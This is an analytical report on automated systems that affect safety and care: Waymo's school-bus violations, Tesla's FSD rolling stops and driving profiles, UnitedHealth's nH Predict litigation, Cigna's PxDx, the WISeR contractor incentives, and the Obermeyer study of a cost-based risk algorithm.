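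When the NTSB opened its investigation, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week and that none of the violations had involved a collision. He said he was confident that the cars performed better than human drivers around buses, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

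Waymo's statements to the press gave the reductions without confidence intervals, the ranges within which the true values plausibly lie. These ranges are wider when the percentages are based on fewer crashes. Suppose, using invented counts, that human drivers would have had 12 pedestrian injury crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars had one. The reduction is 92%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to nearly 100%. With 120 crashes expected and ten observed, the reduction is the same, but the range narrows to between 85% and 96%. Both ranges assume that the human rate is known exactly, but it is also uncertain because people do not report every minor crash and human drivers cover different roads at different times.

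Even a precise average injury rate would be a poor measure of safety around school buses, because the violations caused no injuries. If each illegal pass had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring a child, Austin's 24 passes would have added 0.024 expected injuries to a record covering 100 million miles, far too few to notice. A fleet can injure fewer people than human drivers do overall and still be more dangerous than they are in one uncommon situation.

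Whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers around school buses is less certain. The Austin district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, so Waymo received roughly 1 in 290 if the counts cover the same period. Its violation rate was worse than average only if its cars made up less than 1 in 290 of the vehicles that met a school bus. Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's rate was perhaps ten times the human one, which on these counts would mean its cars made up about 1 in 3,000 of those vehicles.

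An assistant chief of the Austin police told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the drivers who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second, whereas Waymo kept receiving them. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because its many cars meet far more buses than one commuter does. But the cars share software, so a fault in it, unlike one driver's bad habit, can recur across the whole fleet until the company corrects it.

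Software updates also limit what an average can predict. Koopman argues that if the bus violations were new in autumn 2025, Waymo's earlier safe miles came from different software and did not predict how the new version would behave around buses. The recall supports his argument for the fault it describes, which one software release introduced into a fleet that already had a long record.

Other faults have since appeared in equally specific conditions. NHTSA lists a 2026 recall for software that might slow a car and then let it drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after its cars drove onto closed freeways in at least 13 incidents, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*. Neither source attributes the fault to a preference for speed. In November, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes,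 manual traffic control* reported that California had barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones, and that the company had stopped using freeways nationwide.

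## Tesla's assertive driving profiles and rolling stops

Waymo decides how assertively its whole fleet drives, while Tesla left part of that decision to customers, who could choose a driving profile from a menu. Until early 2022, that choice could allow the car to pass a stop sign without stopping. Tesla's own filing describes this as intended behaviour.

The software was FSD Beta, a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD as sold to car owners is a driver-assistance system, not an automated driving system. The driver must watch the road and intervene when necessary, and remains responsible for obeying traffic law.

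### How a rolling stop worked

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for what the company called a "rolling stop":

- The driver had enabled the function in the profile settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop, an intersection where every road has a stop sign.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
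- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
- Every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Two Tesla driving profiles, "Average" and "Assertive", allowed rolling stops, according to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs*. The car could go through a stop sign at up to 5.6 mph if seven conditions were met. Otherwise it came to a complete stop.

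The car could make a rolling stop only if all the conditions were met. This rule is stricter than a weighted sum, but it depends on the car's perception, which can fail. Uber's software, for example, never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. A full stop gives the sensors and the driver more time than a rolling stop to notice someone they have missed. The recall report doesn't define which pedestrians were "relevant".

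Rolling stops saved very little time. Slowing from 5.6 mph to zero and speeding up again at 2 m/s² takes 1.25 seconds longer than rolling through, and a one-second pause brings the difference to about 2 seconds. At $20 an hour, the time saved is worth about 1 cent. If hitting someone at such a low speed does $100,000 of harm on average, rolling stops are worth the risk only if they add fewer than one collision per 9 million stops.

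Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths related to the function when it filed the recall report on 27 January 2022. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). The absence of known crashes is limited evidence of safety when the acceptable collision rate is so low. It would take about 27 million rolling stops without a collision to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 9 million. The 53,822 recalled cars would have made that many in about 100 days if each made five a day, but Tesla did not report how many they made.

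### The recall

According to the recall report, Tesla released the rolling-stop function to a small group of FSD Beta users on 20 October 2020. Engadget's *Tesla recalls Full Self Driving feature that lets cars roll through stop* instead dates its first appearance to late 2021, when Tesla introduced the Assertive profile. The recall report is the better source for the date, though many more drivers may have encountered the function once it was in the profile menu.

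NHTSA officials met Tesla on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function, and Tesla decided on a recall the next day. The company's notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, describes the recall as proactive, but the meetings suggest that the regulator's attention contributed to the decision.

Tesla disabled rolling stops through an over-the-air software update that it expected to start sending out in early February. The recall report lists no other change, so the recall did not cover the rest of the Assertive profile.

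A year later, Tesla recalled FSD Beta again, this time in 362,758 vehicles. Tesla had removed the deliberate rolling stop, but Fortune (2023) reported that the software could still fail to stop completely at intersections and did not always follow speed limits. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, NHTSA had asked for the recall after identifying concerns about four kinds of road situation.

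### What a driving profile changes

In Tesla's description of the Assertive profile, quoted in APH Networks' *Tesla recalls over 54,000 models over FSD update that disobeys stop signs*, the car would follow at a smaller distance, change lanes more often to gain speed, stay in passing lanes, and might make rolling stops. CarExpert explained that the extra lane changes helped the car drive at the speed limit instead of staying behind slower traffic. Tesla's description gave no figures for these habits and did not mention exceeding the limit.

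In October 2025 Tesla introduced a profile called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than its existing "Hurry" profile. NHTSA responded that it was in contact with Tesla to gather information, and that the human driver was responsible for complying with traffic laws.

Driving at 30 mph instead of 25 mph saves 24 seconds per mile, but it can put a pedestrian at much greater risk. Suppose someone steps out 20 metres ahead of a car that takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². At 25 mph the car would stop in almost exactly that distance, while at 30 mph it would hit the person at about 21 mph.

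A shorter following gap mostly endangers the people in the two cars, but it also blocks more of the view from the car behind. A cyclist or pedestrian crossing ahead of the leading car becomes visible later, and the following car has less room to respond.

### The inquiry into traffic violations

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD on 7 October 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 2,882,566 vehicles and 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The crash reports in its table came to NHTSA under a standing order on automated driving and driver assistance. Some incidents appear in more than one row.

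| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to obey a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes, crossing a double yellow line or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Four of the six red-light crashes injured someone. By 3 December NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). These counts don't give a rate, because they depend on who chose to complain and on how far people drove with FSD engaged. NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage.

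A week before its answers were due on 19 January 2026, Tesla asked for five more weeks. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records that Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand after a keyword search. Most of the search results were unrelated to traffic violations, so the figure is not a count of offences. NHTSA later granted further extensions. On 4 March it gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its tests and software changes, and recorded an agreement that this material would cover only the current version, FSD (Supervised), and not FSD Beta, which had contained the rolling stop.

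Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* reported in April 2026 that NHTSA and Tesla had held a series of meetings about the violations. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* listed no upgrade, closure or recall for the inquiry. NHTSA had meanwhile upgraded a separate inquiry into how FSD handles glare, dust and other causes of poor visibility to an engineering analysis. According to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, this stage means the agency has found enough to suggest a real and significant problem.

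### Did a faster profile cause the violations?

The link between the setting and rolling stops is documented. Tesla designed the cars to pass stop signs without stopping and offered this to drivers as part of a profile. Tesla didn't give a reason for the function in its recall report, but the same profile included shorter gaps and extra lane changes, so the aim was almost certainly to save time or drive more like a hurried human. No injury is known to have resulted.

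The later violations caused injuries, but no published evidence connects them to a driving profile. NHTSA attributes them to FSD's commands but does not explain why FSD issued those commands. Some of the red-light incidents look more like perception errors than effects of a preference for speed. In at least some, the car had stopped completely before driving through the red light, and several happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Repeated failures at one intersection suggest a confusing signal or a map error, because a general preference for speed would affect intersections everywhere.

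An assertive profile could more plausibly contribute to driving in the wrong lane, since a car that changes lanes more often has more chances to enter the wrong one. But misread road markings would also explain these incidents.

NHTSA's request may not settle whether the faster profiles cause more violations. The agency asked for 33 pieces of information about each incident, including the software version, the location and the timing of any alert, but not the profile the driver had selected. Tesla's logs might contain it. Comparing violations per mile between profiles would not be enough, because people who choose a fast profile may also drive on different roads or supervise less carefully. Tesla could get a better comparison by replaying the same scenes through the same software under each profile.

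Crashes in which FSD was engaged should be interpreted with similar care. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) describes a case in which the driver had overridden the software. In another fatal crash, a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that driver assistance was engaged, according to Tesla's data. Nothing published links that death to the rolling-stop function, which worked only at very low speed and at all-way stops.

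### The driver's choice and the pedestrian's risk

One argument for faster profiles is that a car driving much more slowly than the traffic around it invites tailgating and overtaking. The Zoox recall also showed that unexpected caution can injure people. This argument is convincing on a busy motorway, but much less so at an empty stop sign, where a two-second wait endangers nobody behind the car, or on a residential street where matching the traffic means speeding.

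Drivers may also turn FSD off if it seems too cautious. A faster profile that they leave on could therefore prevent more crashes than a cautious one they turn off, but only if FSD drives more safely than they do even in the faster profile. That would require evidence for each profile.

One could defend rolling stops in the same way. Human drivers often roll through stop signs too, sometimes without checking for pedestrians. A car that does so only after seven checks might be safer than the average driver. It would still be less safe than the same car making a full stop, which the software could do every time with almost no downside.

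Supervising drivers accept responsibility by engaging FSD, and NHTSA agrees that they are fully responsible. But its inquiry also covers whether FSD's unexpected manoeuvres leave them enough time to intervene. Some of the reported moves into opposing lanes gave little warning. Being liable for a crash doesn't help a driver prevent it, and automation complacency can affect a Tesla owner as it did the Uber operator. Musk himself has weakened the argument that responsibility lies with the driver. Asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", according to Digital Trends.

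Even a perfectly attentive driver can consent only to their own share of the risk. Suppose a fast profile saves a driver two minutes, worth 67 cents at $20 an hour, but adds risks that cost the driver 20 cents and people outside the car 80 cents. The driver gains 47 cents and so has good reason to choose it, but the total cost exceeds the benefit by 33 cents. Planners that count only the risk to their own vehicle have the same flaw, but here a person introduces it by selecting a profile. Pedestrians have no say in the choice and usually cannot tell which profile an approaching car is using.

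Human drivers also impose risks on pedestrians, and traffic law limits how much risk they may impose. A stop sign protects anyone who might be crossing, so a driver has no right to waive that protection for them. Tesla could respect this and still offer profiles that let drivers choose, within safe limits, how gently the car accelerates or how readily it changes lanes on a motorway. Drivers would not be able to choose whether the car obeys speed limits or makes complete stops.

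The responsibility argument does not apply to Tesla's robotaxis, which run on an ADS with no customer supervising the driving. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that they speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles and lists four reported incidents, with no crashes or injuries. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) notes that videos from the service's launch in June 2025 had already shown cars exceeding the limit. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open an investigation. If the allegation is true, Tesla itself will have to explain the speeding, whether its software missed the school-zone limit or its engineers allowed the cars to exceed it.

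## Insurers' predictions of how long patients need care

UnitedHealth is the largest provider of Medicare Advantage plans. Its nH Predict software forecasts how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The company says a physician decides whether it keeps paying, much as Tesla's supervised software leaves the driver responsible for what the car does. Patients and their families allege in a class action that the forecast in effect made the decision, and that some patients deteriorated or died after losing coverage.

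Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In Medicare Advantage, a private company provides the benefits under contract. The plans cover post-acute care, meaning rehabilitation or nursing care after a hospital stay, but the insurer can stop paying while the patient is still in a care facility.

The lawsuit is named after Gene Lokken, who fractured his leg and ankle in a fall in 2022, at age 91. Healthcare Dive reported that, according to the suit, UnitedHealth ended his coverage after two and a half weeks in a skilled nursing facility, against his physicians' advice. His family paid up to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

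### From a patient's records to a coverage decision

naviHealth, a company that manages post-acute care for insurers, developed nH Predict. It began working for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought it the following year. The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) states that the tool takes a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function and compares them with those of similar patients in a database of six million. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum told the trade publication Becker's, in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, that the tool also considers cognition and the ability to perform daily activities, and that it is not generative AI. The exact method of matching is not public.

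The resulting report estimates the patient's length of stay, intensity of therapy, likely gains in function, risk of returning to hospital and need for help afterwards. It also describes where similar patients went when they left. Some of this is useful, since a family that knows a discharge is about two weeks away can arrange home care or have a ramp fitted.

A naviHealth vice president explained under oath how the forecast is used once a patient is in a skilled nursing facility. Her statement accompanies UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), and it describes these steps:

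1. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, sets a date for reviewing whether the patient still needs the facility. nH Predict helps to set the date, but the coordinator has the final say.
2. On that date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either authorises a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician.
3. The medical director applies Medicare's criteria and decides whether to end coverage. Coordinators can approve care but cannot deny it.

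Medicare's main criterion for covering care in a skilled nursing facility is whether the patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that, in practice, only such a facility can provide. The length of similar patients' stays is not part of this criterion. UnitedHealth Group says its medical directors apply the criterion to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

The plaintiffs describe the last two steps differently. They allege that the forecast determined when UnitedHealth would stop paying, and that staff could not depart from it whatever the treating doctors advised. UnitedHealth's account has also become more detailed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) recorded that the company denied any use of nH Predict, but according to the sworn statement a year later, the tool had a role in scheduling reviews.

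That role matters even if every physician ignores the forecast, because coverage can end only at a review, and an early forecast brings the first review forward. More frequent reviews also create more opportunities for error. If physicians wrongly ended coverage at 5% of reviews, a patient with two reviews would face about a 10% chance of wrongly losing coverage, and a patient with six would face about 26%. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth reviewed patients again as soon as they won an appeal and then issued another denial.

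naviHealth also used the tool before admission. From 2019 to May 2023, its staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for skilled nursing care to a medical director. They therefore produced a forecast for exactly those requests that a physician might deny. UnitedHealth states that the physicians never relied on these reports to deny care, and that it has never used the tool for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals.

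### Why an average is a poor limit

A forecast can be right on average and still be a bad limit for an individual patient. Suppose that ten past patients who closely resemble a new one needed 8, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 19, 25 and 42 days of care, an average of 17. This table shows what would happen if an insurer stopped paying for all such patients on a fixed day.

| Last day of coverage | Patients who still need care | Days of needed care left unpaid |
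|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 of 10 | 46 |
| 17 (the average) | 3 of 10 | 35 |
| 25 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

If the insurer stopped paying at the average, it would cover 135 days instead of 170, about a fifth fewer. All 35 unpaid days would fall on the three patients who recovered most slowly, with 25 of those days falling on one person. A check of the forecast's average accuracy would reveal no error.

Records of six million past patients can give a very precise average stay for a given kind of patient, but more data would not remove the variation around that average, because an infection or a second fall may happen after the forecast. It would be better to use the same data to report the range. A coordinator who read "most patients like this leave between day 10 and day 25" would have less reason to treat day 17 as a deadline.

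Past stays are also a proxy for need, as the cost of care is in some hospital algorithms. A patient may have left on day 12 because she had recovered, or because her insurer had stopped paying. If the database records both as 12-day stays, the forecast reflects past coverage decisions as well as recoveries. Insurers that shorten stays to match the forecast would add shorter stays to the data behind the next version. It is not known whether naviHealth corrects for this.

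*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Morbey and colleagues, 2026) lists ten stays from the named plaintiffs' cases in which UnitedHealth ended coverage within a fairly narrow range, after between about 8 and 19 days. One man, Frank Perry, was admitted four times and lost coverage each time, after 19, 10, 12 and 14 days. *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), from a similar case against the insurer Humana, states that patients can typically receive up to 100 days of nursing home care after a three-day hospital stay.

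These stays can't establish that the forecast determined when coverage ended, because lawyers choose plaintiffs with strong grievances and many patients do recover within three weeks. A more informative test would compare the predicted discharge date with the date coverage ended across a large sample of patients. UnitedHealth acknowledges using the forecast to schedule reviews, however, so some coverage would end near the predicted date even if physicians decided every case on its merits. Decisive evidence would come from cases in which the medical records clearly supported a longer stay but coverage still ended on the predicted date.

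### Targets tied to the prediction

The most serious allegation is that naviHealth managers set targets to keep nursing facility stays within 1% of the days projected, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* makes this claim, citing an investigation by the health news outlet STAT. The suit against Humana, which used the same tool, repeats the 1% claim and adds that naviHealth employees had a length-of-stay "budget" and received a bonus if their cases came in under it. The bonus claim is made on "information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiffs think it is true but have yet to prove it.

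A 1% margin on a 17-day forecast is about four hours. None of the ten patients in the example needed a stay within four hours of 17 days, so staff could have met that target for each patient only by discharging some too early and keeping others too long.

The target may instead have applied to the average across a coordinator's caseload, which would be easier to defend but still hard to meet honestly. If a coordinator had 100 patients with the same spread of needs as the ten, and the forecast was perfectly calibrated, the average stay would land within 1% of the forecast only about one time in seven. It would overshoot by more than 1% about 43% of the time by chance alone. A coordinator whose average overshot could improve the figure by referring more patients for possible denial. A 1% margin would reflect something other than chance only for a group of many thousands of patients.

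Coordinators cannot issue denials, but they can affect how many are issued. naviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators working on continued stays and about 122 medical directors, so coordinators decide which cases the physicians see. Suppose physicians end coverage in half the cases referred to them. If coordinators refer 10% of their reviews, 5% of reviews end in denial. If a target leads coordinators to refer 40%, and physicians still deny half, 20% end in denial. A physician would still sign every denial, so a law requiring physician review would not by itself prevent the increase.

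UnitedHealth Group argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators do not issue denials. It offered documents to show that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied. Those documents would address the allegation that the company paid physicians to refuse care, but not the claim by Morbey and colleagues that it evaluated coordinators directly on their adherence to the forecast.

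STAT's reporting and the complaints make the targets a serious allegation, which naviHealth's appraisals and bonus schemes could confirm or refute.

### What reversed denials can prove

The complaint alleges that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". It bases this figure on the allegation, made on information and belief, that more than 90% of denials are reversed through internal appeals or by an administrative law judge. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

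A reversal rate among people who appeal is not an error rate for all denials. Take 10,000 denials, of which 0.2%, or 20, lead to an appeal. If 18 succeed, the reversal rate is 90%. Nobody has checked the other 9,980. Very different situations would produce the same 18 successes:

| | If 10% of denials are wrong | If 90% of denials are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrong denials that lead to an appeal | 18 | 18 |
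| Correct denials | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct denials that lead to an appeal | 2 | 2 |
| Reversal rate | 90% | 90% |

In the first column, people with a good case are far more likely to appeal. In the second, people are equally likely to appeal whether or not the denial was correct. If each reversal is treated as proof of an error, the appeals alone show only that between 0.18% and 99.98% of denials were wrong. If half of all denials were appealed and the same share of appeals succeeded, the range would narrow to between 45% and 95%.

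Differences in who appeals could bias the figure in either direction. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which makes denials in general look worse than they are. But the patients who most need care may be too ill or confused to appeal, so the worst errors may go uncounted.

Appeals can also succeed for reasons other than an inaccurate forecast. The patient's condition may have changed, or the facility may have sent better records. The plaintiffs themselves allege that UnitedHealth pays the few claims that reach the late stages of appeal to keep them out of court. If so, some reversals are business decisions rather than findings of error. Even a wrong denial can follow from an accurate forecast if someone used the forecast as a limit on coverage.

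The complaint attributes the 0.2% figure to a study by KFF, a health policy organisation, of plans sold under the Affordable Care Act in 2021, which are not Medicare Advantage plans. Someone facing a nursing home bill of thousands of dollars a month may be much more likely to appeal than someone refused payment for a blood test.

Even so, a 90% reversal rate, if accurate, would be concerning because it would mean that the first review was nearly always wrong in the cases that anyone checked. An insurer should then want to examine the rest, which it could do by having independent physicians review the records for a random sample of denials. If they judged 30 of 300 denials to be wrong, the estimated error rate for all denials would be about 10%, plus or minus 3.4 percentage points.

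### The Senate's denial rates

*Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, provides better evidence of a change at UnitedHealth. As Morbey and colleagues quote it, the company denied 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Unlike the reversal rate, the denial rate does not depend on who chose to appeal.

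The rise followed naviHealth's arrival, but naviHealth brought its own staff, training and procedures for reviewing care as well as nH Predict. UnitedHealth Group points out that the Senate report also discusses other software, including a model that authorises requests automatically and a proposed tool to flag denials likely to lead to an appeal. The pandemic fell in the middle of the period and changed which patients went to nursing facilities. Post-acute care also includes rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, for which UnitedHealth says it never used nH Predict.

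A higher denial rate also does not show how many of the denials were wrong. If UnitedHealth had previously paid for many unnecessary stays, some increase would be justified. The figures are strong evidence that the company became stricter after it hired naviHealth, but they only weakly support the claim that the forecast caused the change.

The aim of controlling costs is documented and undisputed. In its own filing, UnitedHealth says that Congress designed Medicare Advantage partly to reduce spending and that regulators expect insurers to limit unnecessary care. The forecast's role in scheduling reviews is also documented, but it remains an allegation that the forecast determined coverage and that patients suffered as a result.

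### The Lokken lawsuit in court

The families of two patients who had died sued in November 2023, and other patients joined later. On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim issued the first major ruling in the case, on UnitedHealth's motion to dismiss it.

Patients must normally complete Medicare's four levels of appeal before they can sue over a denial, and none of the plaintiffs had. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota waived the requirement because patients had allegedly suffered harm that later payment could not undo. The court also reasoned that the alleged cycle of repeated denials, and of late payments to the few who persisted, would make it virtually impossible to finish the appeals.

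Tunheim then dismissed five of the seven claims, including insurance bad faith and unfair practices, because federal Medicare law overrides state law on how insurers make coverage decisions. Tunheim allowed the other two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in every contract. UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions on care, and a court can judge whether the company kept that promise without ruling on Medicare's standards.

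A judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not find that UnitedHealth had broken the promise. UnitedHealth called the allegations "unfounded", according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). The ruling also narrowed what the case can establish. A win for the plaintiffs would show that UnitedHealth let software do a job it had promised clinicians would do, but not necessarily that the forecasts were inaccurate or that any particular patient needed to stay longer.

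The next dispute was about evidence. UnitedHealth had produced nearly 55,000 pages by February 2026, but it resisted handing over documents on the tool's design, the purchase of naviHealth and the evaluation of coordinators. On 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins largely sided with the plaintiffs. According to Becker's, her order required UnitedHealth to produce:

- policies on post-acute claims going back to January 2017, and all documents that analyse or discuss nH Predict
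- records of the naviHealth purchase that concern savings on post-acute care
- performance evaluations and pay records for coordinators and medical directors
- documents on government investigations into its use of AI to decide claims, and on its internal AI review board
- contact details for the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class

The earlier documents make it possible to compare UnitedHealth's practices before and after it adopted the tool. The pay and performance records are directly relevant to the alleged 1% target. If the 300 patients are a random sample, a review of their medical records could provide an estimate of the error rate, which cannot be determined from appeals.

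Elkins denied the plaintiffs' requests for the tool's source code, the medical guidelines behind it, broad financial data and all employees' disciplinary records. Without the code, outside experts may be unable to tell how the tool matches patients or whether it corrects for stays that ended when coverage did, though they could still compare its forecasts with what happened to patients. The lack of disciplinary records will make it harder for the plaintiffs to prove that managers fired employees for departing from the forecast.

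Elkins later moved the deadline for the documents from 30 March to 29 April, after UnitedHealth cited the difficulty of collecting nearly nine years of records, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. On 1 September, she allowed the company to amend its answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The two sides will argue well into 2027 over whether the case can proceed on behalf of all affected patients. Under the *Scheduling Order* that Elkins (2026) issued in May, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than four years after it began.

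### Fast denials at Cigna

An insurer can also save time on the review itself. Cigna's PxDx system makes no forecast and only compares the procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it justified. If they do not match, the claim goes to a company doctor, who can reject it together with many others.

ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of doctors' time in total, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the figure is strong evidence that the doctors relied on the match between codes. It does not measure how many denials were wrong, since a mismatch may mean that the plan does not cover the treatment.

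Cigna replied that PxDx speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests and treatments, does not use AI and runs only after patients have received care. This timing distinguishes it from nH Predict, because a patient whose claim PxDx rejects faces a bill rather than an early discharge. The bill may still discourage them from having the next test.

The lawyers who brought the Lokken case sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and Healthcare Dive reported a second suit in Connecticut. Cigna denies wrongdoing in both. In 2025 the California court allowed part of the case to proceed. Morbey and colleagues note that the court examined sworn statements on whether Cigna's PxDx software had processed particular plaintiffs' claims. Patients seldom know which software handled a claim, so they may struggle to show that it even affected them.

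### Paying contractors to avert spending

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has required little advance approval of treatment. The WISeR programme (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) changes this for selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) designed it to run for six years from January 2026. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for treatments that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee osteoarthritis. CMS pays each company a share of the spending its reviews prevent.

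Paying a contractor a share of the savings from refused care gives it a financial incentive to reduce spending, whatever the software's objective. Suppose a procedure costs $10,000 and the contractor's share is 10%. The contractor earns $1,000 if it refuses the procedure and the refusal stands, and nothing if it approves, whether or not the patient needed the procedure. Critics, including members of Congress, have objected that the arrangement rewards contractors for denying care.

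As safeguards, CMS requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse a request, lets doctors resubmit requests, exempts emergency care, and bases the contractor's payment partly on measures of quality. How well penalties deter wrong refusals depends on how often CMS detects them. If audits caught one wrong refusal in 20 and cancelled the $1,000 payment, the contractor would still keep $19,000 from the other 19. CMS would have to add a penalty of more than $19,000 for each one it caught to make wrongly refusing care unprofitable. Random audits would also measure errors in refusals that patients never challenge.

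## Hospital algorithms that ration care by cost, discharge date and clinic throughput

Hospitals and clinics also ration scarce resources, such as nurses' follow-up calls, case managers' time and the better appointment slots. A patient whom an algorithm ranks too low for extra help usually never finds out, whereas a patient whose insurer stops paying knows and can appeal.

Researchers have studied three systems that each rationed care by a seemingly reasonable measure of efficiency: predicted cost, early discharge or a full clinic schedule. All three favoured patients who already had better access to care. None of the studies measured whether this harmed patients' health.

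### Predicting cost in place of illness

Many US health systems run care management programmes for people with complex illnesses. Dedicated nurses coordinate their treatment, and clinics keep extra appointments open for them. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose who gets in. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

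*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these algorithms. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted that the paper did not name it. Becker's Hospital Review, citing The Wall Street Journal, identified the seller as Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary.

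The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the quantity its developer had trained it to predict, which outsiders rarely get to see. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked their doctors to consider enrolling them if they scored above the 55th.

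Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

This happened because the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and the developer treated that as a measure of need. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and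 discrimination within it.

Suppose two patients have the same four illnesses. One sees her specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year. The other can't get time off work, misses half her appointments and costs $10,000. An algorithm that predicted cost perfectly would rank the second patient lower, although she may need a care coordinator more.

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many Black patients the programme overlooked. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

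### Changing the label

A machine-learning model's label is the quantity it is trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own on the same data, changing only the label. This table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Label | Share who are Black | Their share of everyone's costs | Their share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
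|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

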